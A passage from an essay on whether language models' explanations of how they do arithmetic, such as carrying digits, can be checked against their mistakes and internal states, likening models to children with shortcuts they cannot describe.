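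Researchers can check a model's reports of how it does arithmetic in the same way, by comparing them with its mistakes and its internal states. If GPT-J reported that it carries digits when it adds, for example, its mistakes would give little support to that report.

Being unable to state a method is therefore poor evidence that a person or a network lacks one. The children had a shortcut they couldn't yet describe, and an adding machine carries without describing anything. The inability is better evidence that they aren't guided by a rule, at least if being guided means acting on a rule one could cite as a reason. Being able to state a method is also useful, since a pupil who knows the rule for carrying can find a mistake, teach the method, or apply it in another base. Claude can do some of this by writing out the columns, and its description of carrying may then be true of the steps it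 writes.

A false explanation weakens the evidence that true ones provide. If a model that added in columns gave the same explanation as Claude, its explanation would be accurate. But if it had learned to explain addition only by imitating people, it would have given that explanation however it added.
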